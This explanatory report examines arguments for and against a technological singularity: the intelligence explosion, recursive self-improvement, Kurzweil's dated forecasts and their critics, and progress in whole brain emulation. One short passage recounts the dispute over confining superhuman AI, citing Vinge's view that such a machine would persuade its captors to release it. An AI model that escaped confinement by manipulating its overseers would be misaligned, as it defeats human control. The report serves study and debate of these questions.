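# Arguments for and against a technological singularity: what a sound case must show

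## What does the claim of a technological singularity say?

A technological singularity is a hypothetical break in human history that machine intelligence far above the human level would bring about. The usual argument for one is that people will build machines that are good at designing machines, and those machines will design better ones, which will design better ones again. Each round would take less time than the last, so machines would soon far surpass human ability. Philosophers, economists and AI researchers have argued about this for decades, partly because people use the word "singularity" for several different claims.

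In mathematics, a singularity is a point where a quantity stops being well defined, often because it goes to infinity. The mathematician John von Neumann applied the word to human affairs. His colleague Stanislaw Ulam recalled in 1958 a conversation about ever-faster technical progress, which seemed to be approaching "some essential singularity" after which human life could not continue as we know it. Vinge (1993), in *The Coming Technological Singularity*, quoted the remark and added that von Neumann was apparently still thinking of normal progress, without superhuman minds. The idea of superhuman machines has a separate origin, which Muehlhauser (2012), in *AI Risk & Opportunity*, traced to Alan Turing, who thought in 1951 that thinking machines would soon outstrip us, and to the statistician I. J. Good, who wrote in 1959 of using a well-designed machine to design a better one.

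### Three ideas under one name

Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on self-improving AI, divided views of the singularity into three schools in a 2007 post for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute.

The accelerating change school is associated with the inventor Ray Kurzweil. In *The Six Epochs*, the opening chapter of *The Singularity Is Near*, Kurzweil (2005) describes a coming period of technical change so fast and deep that it permanently transforms human life. He argues that the pace of change keeps rising because advances in technology help produce further advances. He estimates that the pace doubles every decade, so the twenty-first century will contain about 20,000 years of progress at the rate of its opening years. His evidence is a set of historical curves, which he extends to get his dates.

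Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer, thought of the singularity as a horizon beyond which our models of the future are useless, because minds greater than ours would be driving events. He thought such minds might come from AI, computer networks, close links between people and computers, or biological enhancement of the brain, and said he would be surprised if this happened before 2005 or after 2030. The reasoning is that nobody can work out where a chess program will move without playing as well as the program does. Taken strictly, this would rule out all predictions about greater minds, which is too strong, since someone who cannot foresee any of a strong chess program's moves can still foresee that it will beat them.

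Good (1965) gave the classic statement of the intelligence explosion in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*. He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can far surpass every intellectual activity of any human being, however clever. Since designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design still better machines, and an intelligence explosion would "unquestionably" follow, leaving human intelligence far behind. Good concluded that people would need to invent nothing more after the first ultraintelligent machine, provided it was obedient enough to show them how to control it.

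The three ideas support one another in their mild forms but, as Yudkowsky points out in his post, contradict one another in their strong forms. For example, extending today's curve of chip performance to 2099 contradicts both the horizon, beyond which no prediction is possible, and the explosion, which would throw progress off the old curve. So evidence for one idea is not automatically evidence for another.

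From here on, this report discusses the intelligence explosion, because it is the only one of the three with a mechanism whose parts we can check separately. Accelerating change is a pattern in past data that may or may not continue, and the horizon claim assumes superhuman minds without explaining how they arrive. The philosopher David Chalmers made the same choice in *The Singularity* (2010), treating Good's mechanism as the core sense of the word and distinguishing it from a loose sense (fast change with unpredictable results) and a strict one (speed and intelligence going to infinity).

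### The hypothesis in three parts

Thorstad (2024), a critic of the claim, gives the most careful statement of it in *Against the singularity hypothesis*. In his account, AI systems first gain the ability to improve their own general intelligence. Their intelligence then grows at an accelerating rate for long enough to exceed the human level by orders of magnitude. Finally, this growth causes a break in human history, in the sense that humanity's fate comes to depend on the machines. To indicate the size of the intelligence gap, he cites Chalmers, who describes a machine at least as far beyond the most intelligent human as that human is beyond a mouse, and other advocates, who require intelligence a hundred to a thousand times the human level.

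The meaning of "a thousand times as intelligent" is unclear. Thorstad grants the notion of general intelligence for the sake of argument, and Chalmers assumes a scale and promises to do without it later. People can measure narrower things, such as algorithmic efficiency, which is high when a given capability needs little training computation. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) report in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* that the time needed to train a model to the level of GPT-2, a language model from 2019, fell by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026. That is more than nine doublings, but it doesn't show that any system became 700 times as intelligent.

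Each part of the hypothesis can be true even if the next is false. AI could improve AI without accelerating growth, because growth accelerates only if the gain in research ability outweighs the rising difficulty of the remaining problems. Nathan Lambert takes this position in *Lossy self-improvement*, published in his newsletter Interconnects. He expects AI models to become central to AI development, but he also expects friction, with more loss and repetition as laboratories apply more computing power and more AI agents to a problem. He expects the trend to look closer to a straight line than to an exponential curve.

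Acceleration can also begin and then stop well short of superhuman ability. Cunningham and colleagues call this a growth spurt. AI might be very good at improving one component of a system but of little use on another, which then soon limits overall progress. Or the component that AI is improving might be near its ceiling. For example, low-level code that already runs at 50% of the possible efficiency can at most double in speed.

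Intelligence might also pass the human level by orders of magnitude while people stay in charge. The engineer Eric Drexler argued that rules or physical confinement could hold superhuman machines, so that people could examine their results and use them safely. Vinge thought confinement hopeless because a machine that thinks a million times faster than its captors would persuade them to release it. This dispute is separate from the one about growth. The last step could also fail in a more modest way. Cunningham and colleagues describe a narrow acceleration, in which AI rapidly gets better at improving algorithms but the wider economy hardly changes, because practical work requires abilities that do not improve at the same rate. This falls short of Thorstad's first part, which concerns *general* intelligence, but people inside an AI laboratory might be unable to tell narrow from general growth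 for some time.

Chalmers's conclusion could hold even without explosive growth, which critics sometimes overlook. It requires only that far-superhuman AI follow human-level AI within decades. As Thorstad himself calculates, intelligence that doubled every two years, with no shortening of the doubling time, would grow a thousandfold in twenty years.

### What counts as recursive self-improvement

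Good's loop is now usually called "recursive self-improvement", but writers disagree about how much AI must contribute for the term to apply. Researchers at METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, found three uses of the term.

Some writers count any feedback from AI to the making of better AI as recursive self-improvement. Willison (2026), a programmer and blogger, defines it as AI systems helping to train their successors. Lambert requires that the loop be closed, that each generation bring a bigger improvement than the one before, and that the loop keep running without losing efficiency. Marina Favaro and Jack Clark, in Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (2026), require full autonomy, meaning an AI system that designs and develops its own successor without people, and they say that AI has not reached it. In a newsletter from the same month, quoted in Cunningham's *Definitions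 of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026), Clark separates this "maximalist" version from a "prosaic" one, a compounding speed-up in the productivity of AI laboratories.

Two people can therefore agree on every fact and still disagree about whether recursive self-improvement has begun. The technical literature is also imprecise. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026) surveyed 1,250 papers and concluded that terms such as "self-refine" and "self-evolve" conflate fundamentally different ambitions.

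Autonomy and acceleration are independent. Research in a laboratory with no human staff could slow down because each advance was harder than the last. Research could also, in principle, speed up for years while people still chose every research direction, if AI did enough of the remaining work.

For this reason Cunningham and colleagues avoid the term and ask about *self-sustaining acceleration*, which is progress that keeps speeding up even when no outside input, such as the number of human researchers or the stock of computer chips, is growing. They cite an estimate that the stock of chips has been growing about 3.3-fold a year, and progress that speeds up only because companies own more chips is not self-sustaining.

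### Three shapes of growth

We need two more terms to say when acceleration happens. An *elasticity* is the percentage change in an output when one input rises by 1% and the others stay fixed. If 1% more researchers produce 0.5% more results, the elasticity is 0.5. *Diminishing returns* set in when each further improvement takes more research effort than the one before. Thorstad gives the example of drug research, where American regulators approved over forty new drugs per billion dollars of research in the 1950s and fewer than one per billion in the 2000s, after adjustment for inflation. In AI, better systems counteract diminishing returns because they add to the research effort.

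Suppose AI capability, on some agreed scale, takes one year to double for the first time, and nobody adds researchers or chips. Whether a singularity follows then depends on how long each later doubling takes compared with the one before.

| Each doubling takes, compared with the last | Ten doublings (about a thousandfold) | Twenty doublings (about a millionfold) | Elasticity of yearly gain to level reached |
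|---|---|---|---|
| 1.25 times as long | 33 years | 343 years | 0.68 |
| the same time | 10 years | 20 years | 1 |
| 0.8 times as long | 4.5 years | 4.9 years | 1.32 |

In the top row, diminishing returns are the stronger force, so capability rises forever but more and more slowly. This can happen even if AI does all the research. In the middle row, the two forces exactly cancel and growth is exponential. In the bottom row, each doubling improves the researchers enough that the next takes a fifth less time. The doubling times are then 1, 0.8, 0.64 years and so on, which sum to five years, so infinitely many doublings fit into that time. This is a *finite-time singularity*, in which a growth equation reaches infinity at a definite date.

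The last column gives a measurable quantity for each shape, the percentage by which the amount gained per year rises when the level already reached is 1% higher. If that elasticity is *e*, each doubling takes 2^(1−*e*) times as long as the one before, so doublings speed up only when *e* is above 1. Changing *e* from modestly below 1 to modestly above it shortens the time from 33 years to four and a half.

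The middle row, steady doubling, accelerates in absolute terms because it adds more each year, but its percentage growth rate stays constant. Thorstad notes that most advocates have wanted faster growth, in which the percentage rate also rises. His example is a model by the philosopher Nick Bostrom in which intelligence has doubled after 7.5 months, has grown a thousandfold after 17.9 months and becomes infinite at 18 months.

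No physical process can stay on that path. In the bottom row of the table, the 51st doubling would take about seven and a half minutes and the 101st about six thousandths of a second. Someone or something would have to run experiments and build the next system in that time. Chalmers points out that relativity and quantum mechanics rule out unlimited growth of this kind, and that a finite supply of energy would rule it out even without them. A curve of this shape can fit the data well for a while and then fail completely. In 1960, Heinz von Foerster and his colleagues fitted one to world population and found that it would become infinite by 2026 if the growth continued. Growth slowed instead, and Thorstad cites a 2019 United Nations projection that population will level off at around 11 billion by 2100.

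The hypothesis could hold even though infinity is impossible. Chalmers adds that human brains are probably nowhere near the physical limits, so a process that must stop somewhere could still stop far above us. Growth can also accelerate without reaching infinity. Economists distinguish explosions in which output becomes infinite at a finite date from those in which the growth rate rises without bound but everything stays finite at every moment. Suppose the first doubling takes one year, the next half a year, then a third of a year, a quarter and so on. The total time grows without limit, so output never becomes infinite at a finite date. Yet the first ten doublings take just under three years, less than in the bottom row of the table. An *intelligence explosion* in the useful sense is a sustained period of accelerating growth, driven by AI improving AI, that ends far beyond the human level.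 Some authors, including Cunningham and colleagues, use the phrase only for the infinite case, which matters when interpreting their conclusions.

### What a full case has to answer

The popular case starts from forecast dates for reverse-engineering the brain and for immersive virtual reality, so this report first considers how much weight such dates deserve, then what a working computer model of a brain would add. It then examines Good's inference that machines able to design better machines must lead to an explosion. If logic alone does not settle whether that is true, the case depends on facts about AI research. By what steps would AI improve AI, and is the feedback strong enough to outrun diminishing returns? Could a shortage of computing power, data or human work hold it back? How fast and how far could the process go before it met a limit, and how soon would it affect the economy?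 Some of this can already be measured inside AI companies. The last step is to estimate the probability of the whole case, which requires several uncertain things to be true together.

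## Why are forecast dates for brain reverse-engineering and virtual reality weak evidence?

Ray Kurzweil has given the best-known dates for a singularity: human-level AI by 2029 and the singularity by 2045. He also gives dates for brain scanning and virtual reality. Even if all these forecasts came true, we wouldn't know whether AI could improve AI fast enough to cause an intelligence explosion. The forecasts concern when certain technologies will exist, but an explosion depends on how fast research speeds up afterwards.

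### From the law of accelerating returns to 2045

Kurzweil (2001), in *The Law of Accelerating Returns*, sets out the argument at length. It goes roughly like this:

1. Advances in technology speed up further advances, which Kurzweil calls the law of accelerating returns. When one way of making computers reaches its limits, another takes over.
2. The computing power that $1,000 buys therefore grows at a rising rate. It matches one human brain around 2023 and all human brains around 2049.
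3. Brain scanners improve in the same way. By about 2030, robots the size of blood cells ("nanobots") can travel through the brain's capillaries and record every relevant detail.
4. Researchers use such scans to work out the brain's methods and copy them in software, which gives them human-level AI.
5. Human-level AI "will necessarily soar past" us, because machines are faster, remember perfectly and can copy skills to one another.

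The chapter *Machines of Loving Grace* (2025) cites Kurzweil's predictions that by 2029 an AI will be able to "do everything that any human being ...", and that by 2045 people will have multiplied their effective intelligence a billionfold by merging with AI. Kurzweil has a $20,000 bet with the computing pioneer Mitchell Kapor that an AI will pass as human by 2029. Passing as human is a much easier test than doing everything a human can do, so he could win the bet and still be wrong about the broader forecast.

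Kurzweil supports the first two steps with a small mathematical model. Let *V* be the computing power a dollar buys and *W* the world's knowledge of how to build computers. He assumes that *V* is proportional to *W*, and that *W* grows each year by an amount proportional to *V*. The yearly gain is then proportional to the level already reached, which is an elasticity of exactly 1, so computing power doubles at a steady rate. Because his data show faster growth, he adds spending on computers, which rises exponentially regardless of *V* and *W*. The doublings then speed up, but only because spending rises, so Kurzweil's equations do not produce self-sustaining acceleration.

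The elasticity of 1 is also an assumption. Kurzweil calls it conservative because innovations multiply one another's effects. That supports the idea that knowledge turns into computing power efficiently, but it doesn't show that new knowledge stays equally easy to find. If finding it gets harder, the elasticity can fall below 1.

### How the choice of curve moves the dates

Kurzweil plotted the speed per $1,000 of 49 calculators and computers from the twentieth century. He found that it doubled every three years from 1910 to 1950, every two years from 1950 to 1966, and about every year by 2001. He fitted a curve whose growth rate itself grows exponentially, and extended it. His formula gives about 2.5 billion calculations per second for $1,000 in 2000. The table starts from that figure and projects growth at each of the rates he reports.

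| Growth after 2000 | $1,000 buys one human brain's computation | $1,000 buys all human brains' computation |
|---|---|---|
| Kurzweil's curve | 2023 | 2049 |
| Doubling every year | 2023 | 2056 |
| Doubling every two years | 2046 | 2112 |
| Doubling every three years | 2069 | 2168 |

Kurzweil reasonably gives the latest data the most weight, so his forecast depends on the recent trend continuing. The seventy earlier years of data add little support for that.

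He has a good answer to people who think he underestimates the brain. If the brain needs a thousand times more computation than he assumes, his date slips by only about nine years, and if it needs a billion times more, the date slips by about 24. This is a strength of exponential forecasts, but it too depends on the assumed growth curve. If computing power doubled every two years, the same errors would delay his date by 20 and 60 years.

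Kurzweil (2005), in *The Singularity Is Near*, extends the pattern to the whole history of life. For each milestone, he plots how long ago it happened against the time until the next one. The gaps shrink from two billion years, between the first life and complex cells, to 14 years, between the personal computer and the World Wide Web. The points fall near a straight line on logarithmic scales. Kurzweil anticipates the objection that he picked convenient events, and shows that fifteen different lists of milestones give the same line.

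All fifteen lists could still share a bias, because modern people compiled them and we know the recent past in far more detail than the remote past. There is also an arithmetical problem. If a milestone happened a thousand years ago, the next one on the list came at most a thousand years later, since otherwise it would still be in the future. The longest possible gap therefore shrinks towards the present whatever the true pace of change. A historian who drew the chart in 1900 would probably have seen the gaps shrinking towards 1900.

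Even if we accept the curve, it doesn't give a date for a singularity. Kurzweil stresses that growth rates stay finite throughout. In *Response to 'The Singularity Is Always Near'* (2006), he explains that he uses the word as a comparison with the event horizon of a black hole, beyond which it is hard to see, and not to mean a point of infinity. But a smooth exponential curve has no special point. It looks flat or nearly vertical depending on the scale of the axis, so someone has to pick a threshold, and a billionfold gain is one of many possible choices.

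That threshold is also hard to reach. If AI is at human level in 2029, a billionfold gain by 2045 requires thirty doublings in sixteen years, or about one every six and a half months. Kurzweil's formula for computing power per dollar rises only about two-millionfold over those years. The remaining factor of 500 would have to come from more spending or better software. This calculation also assumes that doubling computing power doubles intelligence.

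### Better scanners and a better understanding of the brain

In the 2001 essay, Kurzweil calls hardware "a necessary but not sufficient condition" and looks to the brain for the software. He expects brain scanning to progress as the human genome project did. Critics once said that project would take thousands of years at the speed then available, but it finished slightly ahead of its fifteen-year schedule.

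The genome example is a good one for data collection. Reading the genome was a task with a known end, and faster machines brought that end closer, but faster reading alone was not enough to work out what the genes do. Similarly, recording a brain's connections is not the same as knowing what its circuits compute.

Kurzweil's evidence of progress in understanding is thinner. He describes a software model of part of the human auditory system, built by the engineer Lloyd Watts, that can locate and identify sounds in real time. He also says that researchers had copied the function of single neurons, then of clusters of tens, hundreds and thousands. The auditory model shows that researchers can sometimes turn biological data into a useful program. But one success isn't enough to establish a rate of progress, and Kurzweil gives no dates for the copying of neurons and clusters. Going from thousands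 of neurons to the brain's hundred billion would take about 25 more doublings, each of unknown length.

Paul Allen, a co-founder of Microsoft, and his colleague Mark Greaves argued in *The Singularity Isn't Near* (2011) that Kurzweil's timetable requires "a massive acceleration" in our understanding of the brain. They expected progress to slow instead, because of what they called the complexity brake. The closer we look at the brain, they wrote, the more variation between neurons we find, so understanding it "is getting harder as we learn more" (quoted in The Dish, *The Pace Of Progress*, 2011). They also compared the brain to a bird, saying that a complete anatomy of a bird would not explain how it flies (reported in Big Think, *Reaching the Singularity*).

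According to a summary in AI Impacts' *Allen, The Singularity Isn’t Near* (2015), Allen considers three ways to get the software for human-level AI: understanding the brain in scientific detail, duplicating a brain, or building something equivalent from scratch. He thinks all three are unlikely by 2045. He thinks duplication fails because even a good scan is of little use to someone who does not know how the scanned parts behave.

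Kurzweil (2011), in *Kurzweil responds*, complained that Allen seemed not to have read *The Singularity Is Near* and had ignored its arguments. Kurzweil does address the point in that book, where he argues that most of the brain's details are random and that a brain region's design is simpler than a neuron's. He had likewise said in the 2001 essay that brain regions are so repetitive that nobody needs to copy every connection. If he is right, much of the variation that worried Allen and Greaves is noise that a model can leave out.

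Cannon (2011) replied differently in *The Singularity Doesn't Need Paul Allen to Understand*, arguing that we can scan and simulate systems without understanding them. This is true up to a point. Simulating a brain doesn't require a theory of thought, but it does require knowing how each kind of part responds to its inputs, which is the knowledge Allen said was missing.

Neither side measured progress in understanding the brain, which is what they disagree about. AI Impacts concluded that Allen's article offers too little support to evaluate his claims, and that we would need comparable measures of progress in brain science and AI. The same criticism applies to Kurzweil, who measured chips and scanners in detail but hardly measured understanding. Allen and Greaves showed that we cannot predict when we will understand the brain from a chart of computing power, but they did not show that understanding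 would come too late.

### Does the small genome make the brain simple?

A year earlier Kurzweil had a more heated exchange with the biologist PZ Myers about how complicated the brain's design is. Myers, in *Ray Kurzweil Does Not Understand the Brain*, was responding to reports that Kurzweil expected researchers to reverse-engineer the brain within a decade, so by about 2020. (Nobody had done it by then, or has since.)

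Kurzweil's estimate, as Myers quotes it, starts from the three billion base pairs of the human genome. Each pair takes two bits, which gives six billion bits, or about 800 million bytes. Much of the sequence is redundant, so compression reduces this to about 50 million bytes. Kurzweil assigns half of that to the brain, which gives 25 million bytes, or about a million lines of code.

Myers replied that the genome does not contain the brain's design. Genes supply molecular tools, and the brain takes shape as cells interact with one another and with their surroundings. His example was RHEB, a protein with 184 amino acids, which Kurzweil's arithmetic would reduce to about 12 bytes. Biologists learned what RHEB does by changing proteins in experiments and measuring the effects on others, and they could not have worked it out from the sequence.

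Kurzweil answered that he had never proposed to derive a brain from a genome. His 2001 essay supports this, since he planned to get the brain's design from scans and used the genome only to estimate the design's complexity.

That estimate is partly right. Heredity cannot pass on more information than it contains, so the inherited part of the brain's design has a short description, but only given a cell, a womb and the laws of chemistry. A computer has none of these, so a programmer would have to supply an equivalent, either by simulating development, which could take enormous amounts of computation, or by finding a shortcut of unknown length.

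A short description can also be very hard to discover. A modern encryption key may be only 32 bytes long, but nobody can find it by trying all the possibilities. So even if a million lines of code would be enough, we could infer almost nothing from that about how long people will take to write them. Those lines would also describe only the brain's inherited design, and Kurzweil himself estimates that experience increases the brain's information content by a factor of more than ten million.

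Myers also claimed too much. He wrote that nobody could simulate a whole brain without knowing exactly how RHEB works, and that Kurzweil would have to simulate all of development. But someone who starts from a scan of an adult brain can skip development. And Watts's auditory model locates sounds without describing any proteins, so a heavily simplified model can reproduce at least some brain functions. Neither Myers's examples nor Kurzweil's byte count settles whether this is true of all of them. Myers made a stronger objection in his follow-up, *Kurzweil still doesn’t understand the brain* (2010), where he wrote that "the miracle of exponential growth is not an answer" to questions about how the work would get done.

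### Virtual reality

Virtual reality comes late in Kurzweil's argument. His 2001 essay gives immersive virtual reality as one example of how people will use technology that is more intelligent than its creators, and no step of the argument for a singularity depends on it.

In 2001 Kurzweil expected full-immersion virtual environments for sight and hearing by the end of the decade, with glasses and contact lenses writing images onto the retina. In another piece he gave the date as 2009. At the TED conference in February 2005 he said that computers would disappear by 2010, and that "images will be written directly to our retina, providing full-immersion virtual reality". He expected that in 2030 nanobots would sit beside the nerve connections from our senses, block the real signals and substitute artificial ones. By then, he wrote, "going to a web site will mean entering a full immersion virtual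 reality environment".

The 2010 forecast failed on any ordinary reading. The science journalist John Rennie checked it that year in IEEE Spectrum's *Ray Kurzweil’s Slippery Futurism*. Computers had spread into phones and tablets, but people already had such devices in 2005. Kurzweil defended a similar forecast, of displays in eyeglasses, by saying that some such systems existed and that he had never said they would be common. Headsets that surround the wearer with images and sound reached consumers some years later, so he was right about the general direction but too early, and wrong about the form. The 2030 forecast is not yet due, though nobody has built the nanobots it requires.

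Kurzweil's own tally is far more favourable. Of 108 predictions in a 1999 book, he counted 89 as entirely correct by the end of 2009 and 13 more as essentially correct, meaning they would come true within a few years, for a total of 94.4%. Rennie objected that many of the predictions are vague enough to fit almost any outcome. For example, Kurzweil stood by his prediction that three-dimensional chips would be common in 2009. Yet according to a market survey, they would hold only about a quarter of the memory market and 6% of the rest of the chip market by 2015.

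Other predictions were too easy to earn much credit. People praise Kurzweil for predicting in 1990 that the public would use computer networks for information and commerce, but the French were already using almost three million terminals for such purposes in 1987. A percentage of correct predictions means little unless we know how many a well-informed person would have got right.

However, which score we accept hardly matters for an intelligence explosion, because AI could improve AI without headsets, and even a perfect headset would not design a better AI system. Virtual reality and AI share some causes, such as cheap computing, so success with one is slight evidence about the conditions for the other. Nanobots are a closer link, because Kurzweil relies on them for both brain scanning and virtual reality. Their late arrival would undermine both forecasts, but it would delay only the brain-based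 route to AI.

### How much credit would a correct date earn?

Kurzweil called reverse-engineering the brain "the most compelling scenario" for getting the software of intelligence. If human-level AI arrived near 2029 as a language model trained on text, his date would be right even though his preferred route was wrong.

Kurzweil would still deserve more credit than a lucky guesser if his date for AI proved right. In the same essay he described another route to AI, training large neural networks to understand language. He expected computers to read and understand documents by the second decade of this century, and people could then have them read all the world's literature. That is close to how companies now build language models. He also thought cheap computing would make several routes possible, and that argument does not depend on brain scans. A year picked at random from the hundred after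 2001 would have had about a 7% chance of falling within three years of the right one, so a correct forecast would be real evidence that extrapolating computing trends helps with dating AI. We should discount that evidence somewhat, because Kurzweil made many forecasts and we tend to remember the forecasters who turned out right.

The sceptics' record should be judged in the same way. If nobody reverse-engineers the brain by 2029, or by 2045, that counts against Kurzweil's preferred route but not against an explosion that starts from another kind of AI. Allen considered AI built from scratch but dismissed it because he thought the field was far from success and not improving exponentially. Progress since 2011 has come mainly by that route, so his dismissal of it is now the weakest part of his case. He and Greaves also wrote that a singularity "might one day occur", so their disagreement with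 Kurzweil was largely about timing.

Even if human-level AI arrived in 2029, as Kurzweil predicts, that would not show that a singularity would follow by 2045. The advantages he lists for machines (speed, perfect memory and easy copying) could increase research capacity greatly and all at once, but the result might be only a growth spurt. Kurzweil imagines a thousand scientists, each a thousand times more intelligent and a thousand times faster than today's, who then make themselves even more intelligent. He does not estimate how much harder each further gain would be.

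The 2029 forecast is also about the wrong ability. It is for machines that can do "everything that any human being can do", but an intelligence explosion needs AI that can do AI research. Such AI might arrive before machines can fix a boiler or nurse a patient, so the forecast could fail while an explosion was already under way.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that someone gives a 20% chance that the feedback from AI to AI research is strong enough for an explosion. If it is, AI may already be speeding up its own development, so human-level AI by 2029 is a little more likely, say 30% compared with 25% if the feedback is weak. The two figures are close because developers need much the same chips, data and human research to reach human level either way. Seeing human-level AI arrive by 2029 should then raise the 20% to about 23%.

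## What would a working brain emulation add to the case?

Researchers in a small field are trying to learn how the parts of a scanned brain behave, which is the knowledge Allen said was missing. Their goal is *whole brain emulation*, a computer model of a particular brain that is detailed enough to behave as that brain does, for the same internal reasons. If it worked, we would have a machine as intelligent as a person.

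Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom set out the field's programme in *Whole Brain Emulation: A Roadmap* (2008). *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) reviews progress since then. It keeps the roadmap's distinction between a simulation, which matches a brain's outputs by any means, and an emulation, which produces them through the same internal causes. For example, a language model trained on someone's diary could imitate the writer's style, but if asked about a childhood memory that is not in the diary, it would probably make one up. An emulation would retrieve the memory or report that it had none.

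### Structure, activity and a model that runs

An emulation needs a map of the brain's structure, recordings of its activity, and a model that runs on a computer.

The map, called a connectome, shows the neurons and the connections between them. To make one, researchers preserve a dead brain chemically, cut it into slices tens of nanometres thick and photograph every slice with an electron microscope. Software then traces each neuron from slice to slice, and people correct its mistakes in a step called proofreading.

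A connectome leaves out how strongly one neuron affects another. Researchers find that out by recording living brains, with electrodes or by making neurons glow when active. They use some of the recordings to set the numbers in the model's equations and keep the rest to test its predictions. They can also connect the model to a simulated body and compare its behaviour with the animal's.

The table shows how far each part had got by 2025, according to Zanichelli and colleagues.

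| Animal | Neurons | Structure | Activity | Models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worm (*C. elegans*) | 300 | About ten complete maps | About half the neurons at once | A 136-neuron model crawls in a simulated body |
| Fruit fly | 140,000 | Complete maps of a female brain and a male central nervous system | Most of the brain, but rarely cell by cell | Whole-brain models predict feeding and grooming responses |
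| Zebrafish larva | 100,000 | Images of whole brains, with proofreading still under way | About 80% of neurons, once a second | Models of single circuits |
| Mouse | 70 million | One cubic millimetre, 0.2% of the brain | About a million neurons, twice a second | Models of parts of the cortex |
| Human | 86 billion | One cubic millimetre, under 0.0001% of the brain | Tiny regions, in hospital patients | Human-scale simulations with estimated wiring |

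The worm is the most discouraging case in the table. Nobody has a good emulation of its 300 neurons, even though researchers published its wiring in 1986 and a single chip of that decade could run about 2,000 simple model neurons, as Max Schons notes in *Building Brains on a Computer* (2026). One reason is that the worm twists as it crawls, so researchers lose track of its neurons. Another is that its neural activity is hard to predict from its wiring. In an experiment described by Zanichelli and colleagues, Randi and colleagues (2023) stimulated neurons in the worm's head and measured how signals travelled between 23,433 pairs. The signals often took different routes from those expected from the wiring, because neurons also release chemicals that act outside their direct connections.

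More recordings would help, but many are needed. Simeon and colleagues (2024) trained neural networks on recordings from 284 worms, and the networks could predict a worm's brain activity for roughly 20 seconds. Predicting about two minutes would take recordings from about 8,400 worms, if accuracy keeps improving with data at the same rate. Results like these support the conclusion in the short summary of *State of Brain Emulation 2025* (2025) that the main barrier is a shortage of good experimental data, rather than hardware or algorithms.

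Results from the fly are more encouraging. Shiu and colleagues (2024) modeled almost every neuron in the fly's connectome with the same simple equation. Each neuron adds up its incoming signals, fires when they reach a threshold, and resets. They set the strength of each connection by the number of contacts between the two cells, and tuned only one number for the whole brain. When they activated the model's sugar-sensing neurons, activity spread to the neuron that extends the fly's feeding tube. The model's predictions were right in 91% of 164 experimental tests. That is impressive with only one tuned number, but the tests mostly concerned two circuits, for feeding and for cleaning the antennae. The model's neurons are also silent until someone stimulates them, and the model does not learn.

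In March 2026 the company Eon Systems connected this model to a virtual body and announced the first brain upload with several behaviours. The virtual fly walks, cleans its head, turns towards a smell and eats. The Russian science newspaper Троицкий вариант — Наука, in *Можно ли запустить мозг по карте его связей?* (2026) ("Can one run a brain from a map of its connections?"), points out that little of the underlying model comes from measurement. The connectome supplied the wiring and the number of contacts, and everything else was either another model's prediction or a single value for the whole brain. When The Decoder covered the claim in *Startup claims first full brain emulation of a fruit fly*, Eon had not released the part that links brain to body. Without it, outsiders cannot tell how much of the walking comes from the fly's circuits and how much from the engineers' link.

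The largest simulations mainly show what the hardware can do. A team used the Japanese supercomputer Fugaku to run a model of the mouse cortex with nearly ten million neurons and 26 billion connections, according to SciTechDaily's *Scientists Built a Digital Mouse Brain and It’s Wildly Realistic*. In 2024, researchers at Fudan University simulated 86 billion neurons on 14,000 graphics processors (GPUs, the chips that run most AI), at 1/120th the speed of a real brain. Both teams had to estimate the wiring, because nobody has mapped all the connections in a whole mouse or human brain. The Fudan team based its estimate on an MRI scan of one author's brain, as Schons recounts, and gave each neuron only a tenth to a fifth as many connections as a real one has.

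### When could we afford a human connectome?

The cost of mapping a neuron is the easiest of these to project. *State of Brain Emulation 2025* puts it at about $16,000 in 1986 and projects about $1 by 2030, which means it would halve about every 3.2 years. At $1 per neuron, a human connectome would cost $86 billion. If the cost kept halving at the same pace, it would reach $1 billion around 2050.

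However, recent projects on small animals cost about $100 per neuron, so up to 2025 the cost halved only every 5.3 years, not every 3.2. To reach $1 per neuron by 2030, it would have to halve every nine months. The projected date depends mostly on which rate we extrapolate.

| Assumption | Human connectome for $1 billion |
|---|---|
| $1 per neuron in 2030, then a halving every nine months | 2035 |
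| $1 per neuron in 2030, then a halving every 3.2 years | 2050 |
| $100 per neuron in 2025, then a halving every 5.3 years | 2095 |

The cost of mapping a brain's connections may well fall suddenly, mainly because proofreading, which accounts for most of it, could be automated. A person needs 20 to 30 minutes to proofread a fly neuron but 40 hours or more for a mouse neuron, which is larger and has more branches. Schons estimates that proofreading alone would cost about $1,000 per rodent neuron, or $70 billion for a whole mouse brain. The Wellcome Trust, a research charity, estimated in 2023 that a mouse connectome would need $7–21 billion of proofreading but only $200–300 million of imaging.

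Google has since released PATHFINDER, a tracing tool that reduces human proofreading about 80-fold. The research organisation E11 Bio is trying to make neurons easier to tell apart by giving each one its own combination of coloured proteins. Schons thinks researchers could combine these methods with a gel that swells brain tissue until ordinary light microscopes can resolve it, and so map a mouse brain in about five years for $100 million. He estimates that the first human connectome would cost about $100 billion. This is a reasonable forecast, but it depends on methods that nobody has yet used on a whole mammalian brain. The past data come from worms, flies and fish, so we can infer little from them about whether those methods will work at that scale.

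### What this date leaves out

Even with a free connectome, an emulation would also need recordings of neural activity. Recording every neuron in a human brain 200 times a second would produce about 17 trillion measurements per second, while the best mouse recordings produce about two million. Recording capacity has grown roughly fivefold per decade since the 1980s, and at that rate closing the gap would take about a century. The gap may never close, because light does not travel far through brain tissue and electrodes damage it.

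Researchers therefore hope to skip most of the recording. They would measure both structure and activity in small animals, learn how structure determines activity, and then infer a human brain's activity from its structure. Learning that relationship requires both kinds of data from the same animal. A team from Harvard, Janelia and Google has recorded 70,000 neurons in a single zebrafish larva and then imaged its brain. The work has cost more than $10 million since 2019. If the inference works for mammals, the century-long gap in recording matters much less.

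Nobody knows how much biological detail an emulation needs. Besides neurons and their connections, it may also need to include hormones, direct electrical contacts between cells, and the glial cells that surround neurons. Sandberg and Bostrom estimated that emulating a human brain would take 10^18 operations per second if the firing of neurons is enough, 10^22 if the model must include the electrical behaviour of each neuron's parts, and 10^25 if it must also include the cell's chemistry. They expected a million-dollar computer to reach these levels in 2019, 2033 and 2044, so uncertainty about the biology moved their hardware date by up to 25 years. This uncertainty affects scanning too. Electron microscopes capture very little chemistry, and if researchers later find that they needed it, they cannot scan the same brain again.

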